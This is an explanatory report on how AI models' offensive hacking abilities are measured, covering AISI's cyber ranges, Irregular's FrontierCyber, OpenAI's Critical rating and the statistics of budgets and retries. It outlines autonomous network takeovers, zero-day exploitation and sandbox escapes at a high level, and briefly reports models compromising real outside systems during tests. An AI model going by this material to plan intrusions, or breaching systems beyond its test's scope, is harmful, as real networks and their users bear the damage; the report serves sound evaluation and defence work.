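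By March 2026, AISI had tested seven models on its two ranges, and none had completed either. The following month, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

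AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Both checkpoints had the same name, so readers need to know which one AISI tested to interpret a "Mythos Preview" score.

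The other range, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as factories and power stations. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure was not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When the stages of a range depend on earlier ones, an agent that gets stuck near the start never reaches the later stages, and its ability at them goes unmeasured. Evaluators can start some runs further along the path or give hints to avoid this. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

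### Why steps completed and attacks completed diverge

Average steps and complete attacks can give very different impressions of the same model. In the simplest case, an agent has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each step, nothing that happened earlier affects that chance, and the run ends at the first failure. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p* multiplied by itself 32 times:

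0.98³² ≈ 0.52

0.90³² ≈ 0.03

An agent that is 98% reliable at each step completes about half its attacks, and one that is 90% reliable completes about one in thirty. The 98% agent's completion rate is fifteen times higher, but its average progress is less than three times higher, at about 23 steps compared with about 9 for the 90% agent.

A small improvement in reliability per step can produce a large change in completions. By the same formula, completing 3 attacks in 10 corresponds to about 96.3% reliability per step, and completing 6 in 10 to about 98.4%. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint could have doubled its completions by cutting its failures per step from 3.7% to 1.6%, though with only ten attempts each, some of the difference may be luck.

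Real steps are not independent, however, and AISI's own figures hint at this. Mythos Preview's ten original attempts averaged 22 steps, and three of them reached all 32, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 17.7

If every step had been equally hard and the model had a 30% chance of finishing them all, the unfinished attempts would have averaged only about 12 steps. The model got further than that before it stopped, which suggests that some later steps were much harder than the rest, though seven attempts are too few to be sure.

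When some steps are harder than others, agents finish less often than the formula predicts. An agent that always succeeds at 31 of 32 steps and always fails at the other has an average reliability of 97%. The formula gives it a 36% chance of finishing, but its real chance is zero. If a slightly better version could do that one step, or a person did it for the agent, every attempt would succeed. This is a good reason to publish results for individual steps as well as completions, especially if the worry is about attackers who work alongside the model.

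Other departures from independence make completion more likely. An agent can retry a failed step, so a step it passes half the time becomes 97% reliable with five independent tries. There may also be several routes to the goal, so failing at one step needn't end the attack. Luck early in an attempt also tends to affect the later steps. For example, an agent might find a useful document early in half its attempts and make no mistakes afterwards, but be only 80% reliable at each step in the other half. Its average reliability would be 90%, but it would complete about 50% of its attempts, rather than the 3% expected if the steps were independent.

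The arithmetic therefore helps explain why completions can rise suddenly, but evaluators have to run the whole attack to measure the completion rate because they can't work it out from scores on separate tasks.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models from each other. It built harder ranges over the following months. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports results from the hardest so far.

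Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI also credits the firm with designing and building its earlier ranges. The most important change from those ranges is that nobody planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit an attack path by itself in a network whose security has been reviewed by experts.

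*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated company network with three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions: one for general business, one for managing the network and one for research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the hosts. The agent starts on its own machine with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its only guidance is its goal, which is to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. It proves it has done so by recovering the built-in administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

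GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing. Its medians were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected it to hold out for much longer.

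| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | None | April 2026 |
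| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Because the range had no planted route, AISI couldn't be certain beforehand that it was solvable. If it had tested only Sol, the failures might have meant either that the model was too weak or that the network was secure. The Astra models' successes showed that the range was solvable, which made Sol's failures evidence that the model was too weak.

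AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because those ranges had a planted path that an agent could follow using known techniques.

The result comes with a long list of qualifications, and they don't all point in the same direction.

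AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer could do.

The network's protective software acted automatically, but no security operations centre watched for signs of attack, and neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside nested virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which shields login credentials in memory. Turning these protections off could matter a great deal, since attackers often use stolen credentials to move around Windows networks. The systems also lacked security updates from the last few months before the test, although many real organisations are at least that far behind.

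The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. AISI lists these as differences from real networks, but they don't all make the test easier. Attackers look for old systems and careless users, so a network without them may be harder to break into than one that has them, if both have the same security controls.

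The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the agent make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. AISI had intended the agent to break into the outer hosts first, but it could reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers (the servers that decide who may log in to what), without doing so. The runs therefore show what the models could do once they could reach the inside, but not that they could have broken in through the outer hosts. The Last Ones also begins inside the network.

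The misconfiguration doesn't explain the rest of the attack. The agent still had no account on the Windows network and had to get from there to administrative control of the research section. Real networks also have mistakes like this. This one remained even though a security firm and a national security agency had both worked on the simulated network.

The result shows directly that both Astra models, starting with a connection inside a small but carefully secured Windows network, could take control of its most sensitive part without human help when nobody was trying to stop them. They did so reliably, and a typical run cost a few hundred dollars at most. AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve on these results. According to Constantin, the institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach the company's "Critical" capability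 threshold for cyber.

The comparison with Sol is less vulnerable to these qualifications, because all three models attacked the same range. Even if Zero Energy was too easy in some ways, Sol did not finish it. The best models already can, so whether they finish no longer separates them. The time and cost of each solve still separate GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra, and will remain useful for a while. The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out any runs that didn't finish. This hardly matters if those runs stopped because of technical faults, but if they stopped because the model was stuck, the figure makes it look more capable than it is.

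### AgentCyberRange

Outside researchers can't repeat AISI's tests because the institute doesn't publish its ranges. In June 2026, a team at Fudan University released an open alternative, described in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The alternative has two parts, which the team scores separately.

The web part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Eighteen of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. They put the planted flaws behind ordinary-looking pages, so an agent has to explore the application to find them.

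The network part contains eight ranges with 156 hosts in total. Of these, 43 lie on an attack path and 113 are decoys, which makes the ranges more like a real network, where most machines don't bring an attacker closer to the target. Marker files on each host show how far an agent has got, and those that prove administrator-level control are in a directory reserved for the administrator. Some hosts restart from time to time, and the agent then loses its access unless it has set up a way back in.

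Liu and colleagues tested six agents, each with three attempts of up to two hours. The table gives the results when agents received only a starting address. "Average" is the mean success rate over the three attempts, and "any" counts a target if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and scaffold | Web, average | Web, any | Network, average | Network, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
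| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network score measures partial progress, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% doesn't mean it completed a third of the ranges. In some ranges the best agents took over almost everything, and in others they never got past the entry point. Claude Opus 4.7's score excludes the 12 network runs in which it refused to continue.

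The "average" and "any" columns differ because the agents were inconsistent between attempts. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a standard tool and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit for the same service and got in. The "any" column is more relevant to an attacker who can make several attempts.

The researchers also ran the tests with hints, which helps show at what stage agents failed. At the highest level, the hints identified the type of flaw on each vulnerable web page, or the known weaknesses in the network. With these hints, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web part and 46.3% on the network part. A large share of its web failures had come from not finding the vulnerable page. It found 35% of the flaws that took two interactions to reach from the home page, but only 11% of those that took six. Even with the hints, it failed on more than half of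 the network targets, so finding the weaknesses was only part of its difficulty there.

One network attack that agents failed to complete had four stages. They had to take over an internal wiki, find login details in it for the company's code repository, read the source code of another application, and exploit a flaw in that application. Agents managed the takeover, the stage most like a CTF challenge, but didn't search the wiki properly and never found the login details. They also spent many steps on decoys, whereas an experienced tester would have looked first at the machines most likely to advance the attack.

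These scores no longer reflect the best models, because the newest Astra models are much stronger than GPT-5.5. The two-hour limit also makes the scores hard to compare with AISI's results, where a typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted most of a day or longer. The set-ups will stay useful for longer than the scores, because anyone can check them and run a new model on them. Making them public also increases the risk of contamination, which AISI can reduce for its own tests by keeping its layouts private.

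### The missing defenders

A common objection to range results is that real networks have people watching them. In The Last Ones, nobody responded to the attack, and an agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, calls for tests with active defenders.

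The objection is strongest for long attacks. If an agent had a 5% chance of being detected and removed from the network at each of 32 steps, it would finish undetected only about 19% of the time, even if it made no other mistakes. Retrying greatly raises completion rates in an undefended range, but in a defended one it would make detection more likely, because every failed attempt is another chance to be caught.

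Models seem to have improved less at stealth than at the rest of an attack. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's single-task challenges in network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra also solved Zero Energy in every finished run, while Sol had solved it in none, but better stealth probably doesn't explain that difference.

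Four of the eight ranges in AgentCyberRange require agents to evade defences. Anti-virus software deletes suspicious programs, honeypots (fake services that exist only to attract intruders) record anyone who touches them, and in selected ranges an AI agent plays the defender, reacting to signs such as repeated failed logins. When the anti-virus software removed a program that an agent had installed to keep its access, the agent could alter the program and quickly get back in, so blocking known patterns was often not enough. But agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which an alert security team could have used to find them.

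An agent has no reason to avoid setting off alarms in a simulated network where they have no consequences, so counting the alarms would exaggerate how easily defenders could catch the same model when it was trying to hide. To measure stealth, testers have to give detection a consequence, such as cutting off the agent's access once a defender has identified it, and tell the agent about that consequence beforehand.

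However, adding a defender makes results harder to compare, because the score then depends on the defender as much as on the attacker. A strong defender may stop every model, while a weak one changes little. Human defenders are the most realistic, but they are expensive, learn from one run to the next, and would have to keep watch over runs that last fifteen hours or more. An AI defender is cheaper and easier to repeat, though replacing it with a newer model would change the test. Ghanem said in February 2025 that evading monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check, but nearly two years later Zero Energy had automatic protection and still no one to respond.

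Some real organisations are not much better defended than these simulated networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sent specialists to attack two critical infrastructure organisations, and they gained control of central Windows systems at both. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). An undefended range may be a fairly accurate model of an organisation that wouldn't notice an intruder, though it is a poor model of a bank with a good security team.

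## Tests on current software with no known flaw

Nobody planted a route into Zero Energy, but AISI still built the network for the test. Other evaluators have had models attack copies of everyday products, such as phones, browsers and databases. These copies are meant to be cut off from the outside world. In most of these tests, the testers know of no way in when the run begins, so a model that gets in has probably found a zero-day.

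### Why evaluators turned to current products

Evaluators turned to software with no known flaw partly because models had saturated existing tests. OpenAI had retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench by the time it released GPT-6 Astra. Another reason was contamination, since a model's training data can't contain a published solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

Success against a current product also needs less interpretation. If a model breaks into the current version of a popular database, the result fits the NIST draft's example of evidence for an absolute conclusion, and an attacker with the same exploit could use it that day.

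Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces the company's benchmark of that name, explains why counting the flaws a model finds in popular software is a poor way to measure its capability. A flaw may sit in code that deployed copies never run, or attackers may have no way to send input to that code, so a model that finds the flaw may still be unable to attack anyone with it. The count also depends on which program the model searched, when it searched, what tools it had, and luck.

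Irregular began testing on real software partly by accident. In December 2025, it reported that after it made its evaluations more like production systems, they started turning up real bugs. These included three zero-days in two programs, and the maintainers have since patched all three.

### Setting a goal without knowing the answer

Each FrontierCyber challenge specifies the target system, the outcome the model must achieve, and the starting position, including the model's tools, access and budget. The model chooses how to achieve the outcome.

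In one challenge, the model controls an app with no special permissions on a physical phone and must obtain a file from the phone's downloads folder, which the app isn't allowed to read. As in every challenge, success reveals a flag, so the testers can confirm that the model got past the phone's protections even though they didn't know beforehand whether that was possible.

The model might have reached the flag through a flaw in the phone or a mistake in the test set-up, like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy. Irregular therefore inspects the solutions afterwards, and experts review those that need interpretation. An AI agent helps review the transcripts, using criteria based on a sample that experts graded, but its assessment can't replace the flag as proof of a full solution.

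Partial progress is harder to detect when nobody knows of a working attack, so Irregular plants markers that a successful intruder might find. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning while it is attacking through the browser, information has probably leaked through an unknown flaw. The model gets credit for this even if it never reaches the goal.

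### Predicting difficulty

Irregular has to estimate how hard each challenge is, whereas testers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard the task is because they designed it. Before any model runs, Irregular rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It considers the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, how often people have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, Irregular starts from the closest software it can score, such as the browser if the attack arrives through a web link. It then adjusts that score for the entry point, the goal and the device.

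Irregular expects some of these predictions to be wrong, so it judges a model by its results across the whole set and checks the predictions against what models achieve. This checking can become circular. If a challenge is rated easier because a model solved it, its difficulty is no longer independent evidence of that model's ability. Irregular reduces this problem by also examining the model's techniques, which experts can judge on their merits.

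### The September 2026 results

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

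Astra's successes included exploiting a zero-day in a widely used open-source database to run its own code with the database server's privileges. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. It also found and exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

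The 86 solved challenges don't correspond to 86 zero-days. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a known vulnerability, to test whether the model can exploit it in a realistic configuration. The model may also solve several challenges with a single flaw, because Irregular sets different goals on the same kinds of system.

The predicted difficulty bands didn't sort the challenges well. Sol did no better on Easy challenges than on Hard ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Gaps of a few percentage points could be luck, but if the predictions were good, Sol's success rate should have fallen clearly from Easy to Hard. Perhaps a few flaws each made several Hard challenges solvable, or perhaps the features Irregular uses to predict difficulty affect models less than people. Either way, Astra's 39% on Hard challenges is weak evidence that it can do work specialists would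 find hard, and the specific exploits are better evidence.

The Elite result is less informative than it looks, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time, if the challenges were independent:

(1 − 0.35)⁷ ≈ 0.05

Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges, which suggests that they were harder for it than the Hard ones. At its 39% success rate on Hard challenges, it would have had only about a 3% chance of solving none. Sol also solved none, but this is very weak evidence that the Elite challenges were harder for it, since at its 17% rate on Hard challenges it would have had about a 27% chance of the same result.

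As with Zero Energy, nobody could be sure beforehand that every challenge was solvable, because some targets may have no flaw that anyone could exploit from the starting position. Astra solved 86 challenges, and nobody knows how many of the other 140 can be solved.

Impossible challenges lower both models' scores but don't change the ratio between them. If 60 of the 226 challenges were impossible, Astra's score would rise from 38% of all challenges to 52% of the possible ones, and Sol's from 15% to 20%. Astra would still have solved about two and a half times as many as Sol. The scores can therefore be used to compare the models, but without knowing how many challenges are impossible, they can't show how close either model is to the best possible performance.

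Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes several serious zero-days that Sol found, one of which would have taken an experienced practitioner several days to find and exploit. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so Sol's release added less danger than one might infer from the list alone. Astra, by contrast, found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. Irregular also estimated that, across all its benchmarks, Astra's successful solutions cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

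### OpenAI's own tests and the Critical rating

OpenAI sets capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. It had rated earlier models, including Sol, "High" for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first model to do so.

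A model reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A hardened system has added defences so that one mistake in the software is not enough to let an attacker in.

OpenAI tested the first ability by having Astra attack widely used, hardened products, including a browser and an operating system kernel. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, ready-built copies of the target, and ordinary research tools such as debuggers. It had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as subagents, each working on part of the problem. Security experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to contribute ideas or steer the research. In most AI-assisted vulnerability research,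 by contrast, a human expert suggests where to look and stops the agent from wasting time on dead ends.

Astra found several zero-days in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. The first success took 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then discovered that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it did so after another 12 hours.

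The correction makes the browser result much stronger, because the final attack worked on the version people install. It also shows why evaluators need to check a target's configuration closely, since OpenAI had intended to test a hardened browser and its experts noticed the missing protections only after an attack had succeeded. The second stage began with a human request, so the run was slightly less than fully autonomous, although Astra did the technical work.

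In the operating system test, Astra started as an ordinary user and gained full control of the machine within 12 hours. It found several zero-days in the latest source code and needed only one for the finished exploit.

OpenAI also built a set of 22 smaller challenges called Sandbox Bench, based on the kinds of software it uses to contain AI agents and process files. Nearly all the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. These targets are less hardened than the browser, since OpenAI's real systems have further layers of protection behind them.

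Together with the benchmark results, these tests led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical. The tests are good evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in hardened products by itself, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" of them. OpenAI named two kinds of target but didn't say how many targets it had tried, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate. A company deciding how carefully to guard a model has good reason to act before it can prove that "many" is accurate, because waiting could mean releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The rating therefore doesn't show how often Astra would succeed against a hardened product.

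OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the rating with the condition that the model has "the right tools and access". Two months later, OpenAI also gave the rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Two uses of the word "hardened"

Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI published this finding in the same system card as the Critical rating, so it evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

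Neither company defines "hardened" exactly, but their browser tests can be partly compared. In Irregular's test, the sandbox was off and Astra broke only the JavaScript engine. In OpenAI's, Astra also escaped the sandbox and made the whole attack work on the official release. If a standard browser with its sandbox on counts as fully hardened in Irregular's sense, then the companies' results differ, not just their wording, because Astra broke a fully hardened target in OpenAI's test and never did in Irregular's.

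Different test conditions could explain the success in OpenAI's test and the failure in Irregular's. OpenAI gave Astra the browser's source code, web access, dozens of subagents and 41 hours in total. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet and gave each challenge a fixed budget and starting position.

Different meanings of "fully hardened" could explain the discrepancy over the operating system. OpenAI's kernel was hardened, but Astra began with an account on the machine, access that a remote attacker would first have to gain. Some of Irregular's phone challenges start with only an incoming text message and require the model to take over the phone and keep its access after a restart. Such an attack may need several exploits in a row, each about as difficult as OpenAI's whole test. If Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for targets of this kind, taking over one kernel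 from a local account doesn't qualify.

The two findings are compatible. Astra can break at least some hardened products when it has their source code and a lot of computing power, but neither company has shown that Astra can break the best-defended systems from the outside. Irregular's result matters most for the first Critical condition, because it is the best public evidence against a broad reading of "many hardened systems". AISI's Zero Energy result is relevant to the second condition, which concerns whole attacks, but it came three months after the rating and nobody was defending the network.

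### Targets that change

Current software may change between setting up a test and running it. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular told Sol to run code outside a sandboxed program. Sol looked through the program's source code repository and noticed a recent bug fix that seemed to concern security. Developers had added the fix to the repository 55 minutes before the evaluation began, but the installed version didn't have it. Sol used that lead to build an exploit and found the flag five hours after the fix appeared. Users had to wait four days for a release that included the fix.

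If the test had begun an hour earlier, Sol would have started without its lead and might have failed. Sol still carried out a real attack on current software, and the result shows how little time users may have to install a fix. But it is weaker evidence that Sol could have found the flaw unaided.

For fairer comparisons, Irregular saves a snapshot, a record of the exact challenges, software versions and scoring rules. It compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at about the same time, because even unchanged software becomes easier to attack once people publish its flaws. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in the earlier evaluation and 34 of 226 (15%) in September. The 29 added challenges could explain all 15 extra successes only if Sol solved more than half of them. Changes in the software, the scaffold or the number of attempts may also have contributed. Comparing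 Astra's September score with Sol's earlier one would make Astra's success rate look four times Sol's, when the fair figure is two and a half times.

A successful test also makes the benchmark less useful for later tests. Irregular and OpenAI report zero-days privately to the maintainers, who can then fix them before attackers learn the details. OpenAI also had Astra write the reports and suggest patches. Once the maintainers release a fix, the same attack no longer works on the latest version. Testers can keep using the old version, but the flaw is then known, so the test carries the usual risk of contamination.

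Until maintainers fix the flaws, both companies have to withhold most technical details, so outsiders can't check how serious the flaws were or how much the test conditions helped. They can't repeat the runs either. OpenAI's browser and kernel results show that Astra can succeed, but not how reliably, because the number of attempts wasn't published. Working exploits for current products are also dangerous if a test environment leaks. Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that models from three developers had compromised real outside systems during tests run by Irregular.

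## How tools, budget and isolation change the result

Different test conditions may explain why OpenAI and Irregular reached different findings about GPT-6 Astra. A score depends on the model, its scaffold, tools and token budget, and the number of attempts counted.

In a hypothetical test, an agent has to recover a password from a compiled program without the source code. An expert would start with a decompiler, which turns the program back into something like source code. If the testers forgot to install one, the agent may spend its whole budget reading raw machine instructions and score zero, whereas the same model may finish in ten minutes with a decompiler.

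Successes are therefore more informative than failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a completed task as conclusive evidence of an ability. But although a score supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, it's much less clear how far an ability carries over to a different setting.

### Elicitation

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends that testers try to elicit about as much capability from the model as the attackers in their threat scenario could. Most of its advice concerns the scaffold and the tools.

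Testers should tune the scaffold on a development set, a group of tasks similar to the test set but separate from it. They can use it to try different prompts and agent designs and find out why the agent fails, then run the best version on the test set. If they tuned on the test set itself, they would partly be selecting for luck. Suppose they try ten scaffolds on a test of 30 tasks, and each scaffold would solve half of such tasks in the long run. If the results were independent, the best of the ten would score about 64% on average, even though it would solve only about 50% of new tasks.

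The agent should also have tools like those a human expert would use. The draft lists code interpreters, debuggers, decompilers, file editors and web browsers. It recommends naming the available tools in the agent's first instructions, since an agent may not look for a tool it hasn't been told about.

Testers can tell which failures come from the set-up by reading the transcripts, which record what the agent did. If an agent keeps calling a program that isn't there, the testers can install it. If it solved the task but submitted the flag in the wrong format, they can correct the instructions. If an agent had everything it needed but pursued a hopeless idea for six hours, its failure is better evidence of a weakness in the model.

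Even careful testers will miss some of what a model can do. After release, attackers and security researchers will try it on new tasks and build better scaffolds for it, and no evaluator can reproduce all that work in a few weeks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests estimating these later gains from evidence and allowing for them in the assessment. The allowance should be larger for a model that works very differently from earlier ones, because existing scaffolds may suit it badly. In its draft, the institute gives no formula and says better methods are still needed. A tester could start from how much earlier models improved after release, but that would depend on how well testers had drawn out those models' abilities beforehand.

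Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 set of recommendations to AI companies, calls for them to publish enough about their elicitation for outsiders to judge how powerful and well-tuned the scaffold was. The NIST draft recommends ablation experiments, in which testers remove one technique at a time and measure the change. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, an open-source package for building hacking tests, makes such experiments easier by letting testers run variants of one test with different prompts or permissions without rebuilding it.

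### Token budgets

AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens on its suite of short, self-contained tasks, where it uses a simple scaffold. On its ranges, it has allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many.

The low cap keeps results comparable over time, and without it models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate time horizons. But AISI acknowledges that the capped results understate what the best models can do. Under the cap, for example, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the suite's six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

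The token cap delays saturation by making an old test harder, but it also makes the score depend partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. A model that explores widely before settling on a plan may run out of tokens on a task it would have solved with a higher cap.

AISI found that scores on the ranges would probably have kept rising beyond 100 million tokens. Recent models gained the most from larger budgets. If the same holds for the short tasks, the 2.5-million-token cap understates the abilities of new models more than those of old ones, which probably makes progress look slower than it is.

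The right budget depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. For a direct measurement, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises approximating what an attacker would be willing to pay, and for a comparison it suggests equalising costs across models.

In a direct measurement, too small a budget can hide a real danger. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. If AISI had stopped each run at $150, at least six of the 12 successes would have become failures. The lower score would have understated the danger from a criminal gang, which would readily pay $168 to control a company's network. A budget of $1 million per attempt, on the other hand, would overstate what a teenager could do. Because attackers differ so much in what they can spend, results at several budgets are more useful than a result at one.

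In a comparison, the size of the budget matters less than giving every model the same one. Budgets can be equal in tokens, money or time, and these can produce different rankings. If one model costs four times as much per token as another, equal token budgets allow four times as much money to be spent on it. Equal money is closer to the choice an attacker faces, but it makes the ranking depend on prices, which developers can change at any time.

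An evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget. A hundred million tokens is enough for one long attempt or 40 attempts of 2.5 million each. The long attempt is better for a network attack with many stages, because all 40 short ones might run out of tokens halfway. Short attempts can be better when success depends on an early guess, since each one starts afresh, whereas in a single long attempt the model may stay stuck on a bad idea until the end.

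### Repeated tries

If an agent has a chance *p* of succeeding on each try, it fails each try with a chance of 1 − *p*. Over *k* independent tries, its chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and gets ten tries:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Evaluators could accurately report this agent's score as 20% if they count the average attempt, or as 89% if they count the best of ten.

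| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Counting the best of many tries can also hide differences between models. A model that succeeds on 40% of tries is twice as reliable as one that succeeds on 20%, but their chances of at least one success in ten tries are 99% and 89%. The ratio shrinks less on very hard tasks, where chances of 1% and 2% per try become about 10% and 18% over ten tries.

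The formula uses the chance of success on a particular task, and an average over many tasks is a poor substitute. A score of 20% might mean that the agent has a 20% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in five and never solves the others. In the second case, ten tries would still give 20%. Most real results lie between the two. On the web part of AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 16.1% of attempts. If every target had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 41% of them at least once in three tries, but it solved 28.2%. If evaluators publish only an average, readers can't work out what further tries would achieve.

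Repetition also helps most when someone can recognise a success. An attacker knows when an exploit has worked, so one success among many failures is enough. But an attacker who asks whether a piece of code contains a flaw can't immediately tell which answers are right. The NIST draft mentions taking a majority vote in such cases, but this usually gains much less. If each independent attempt has a 60% chance of being right, five attempts at an exploit produce at least one success about 99% of the time, while a majority vote over five answers is right about 68% of the time.

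Whether an attacker gets many tries depends on the stage of the attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives two examples where a model can try repeatedly: sending many inputs to a website that may be vulnerable, and debugging an exploit against a local copy of the target. The victim doesn't see failures on a local copy, so the best of many tries is the right measure there.

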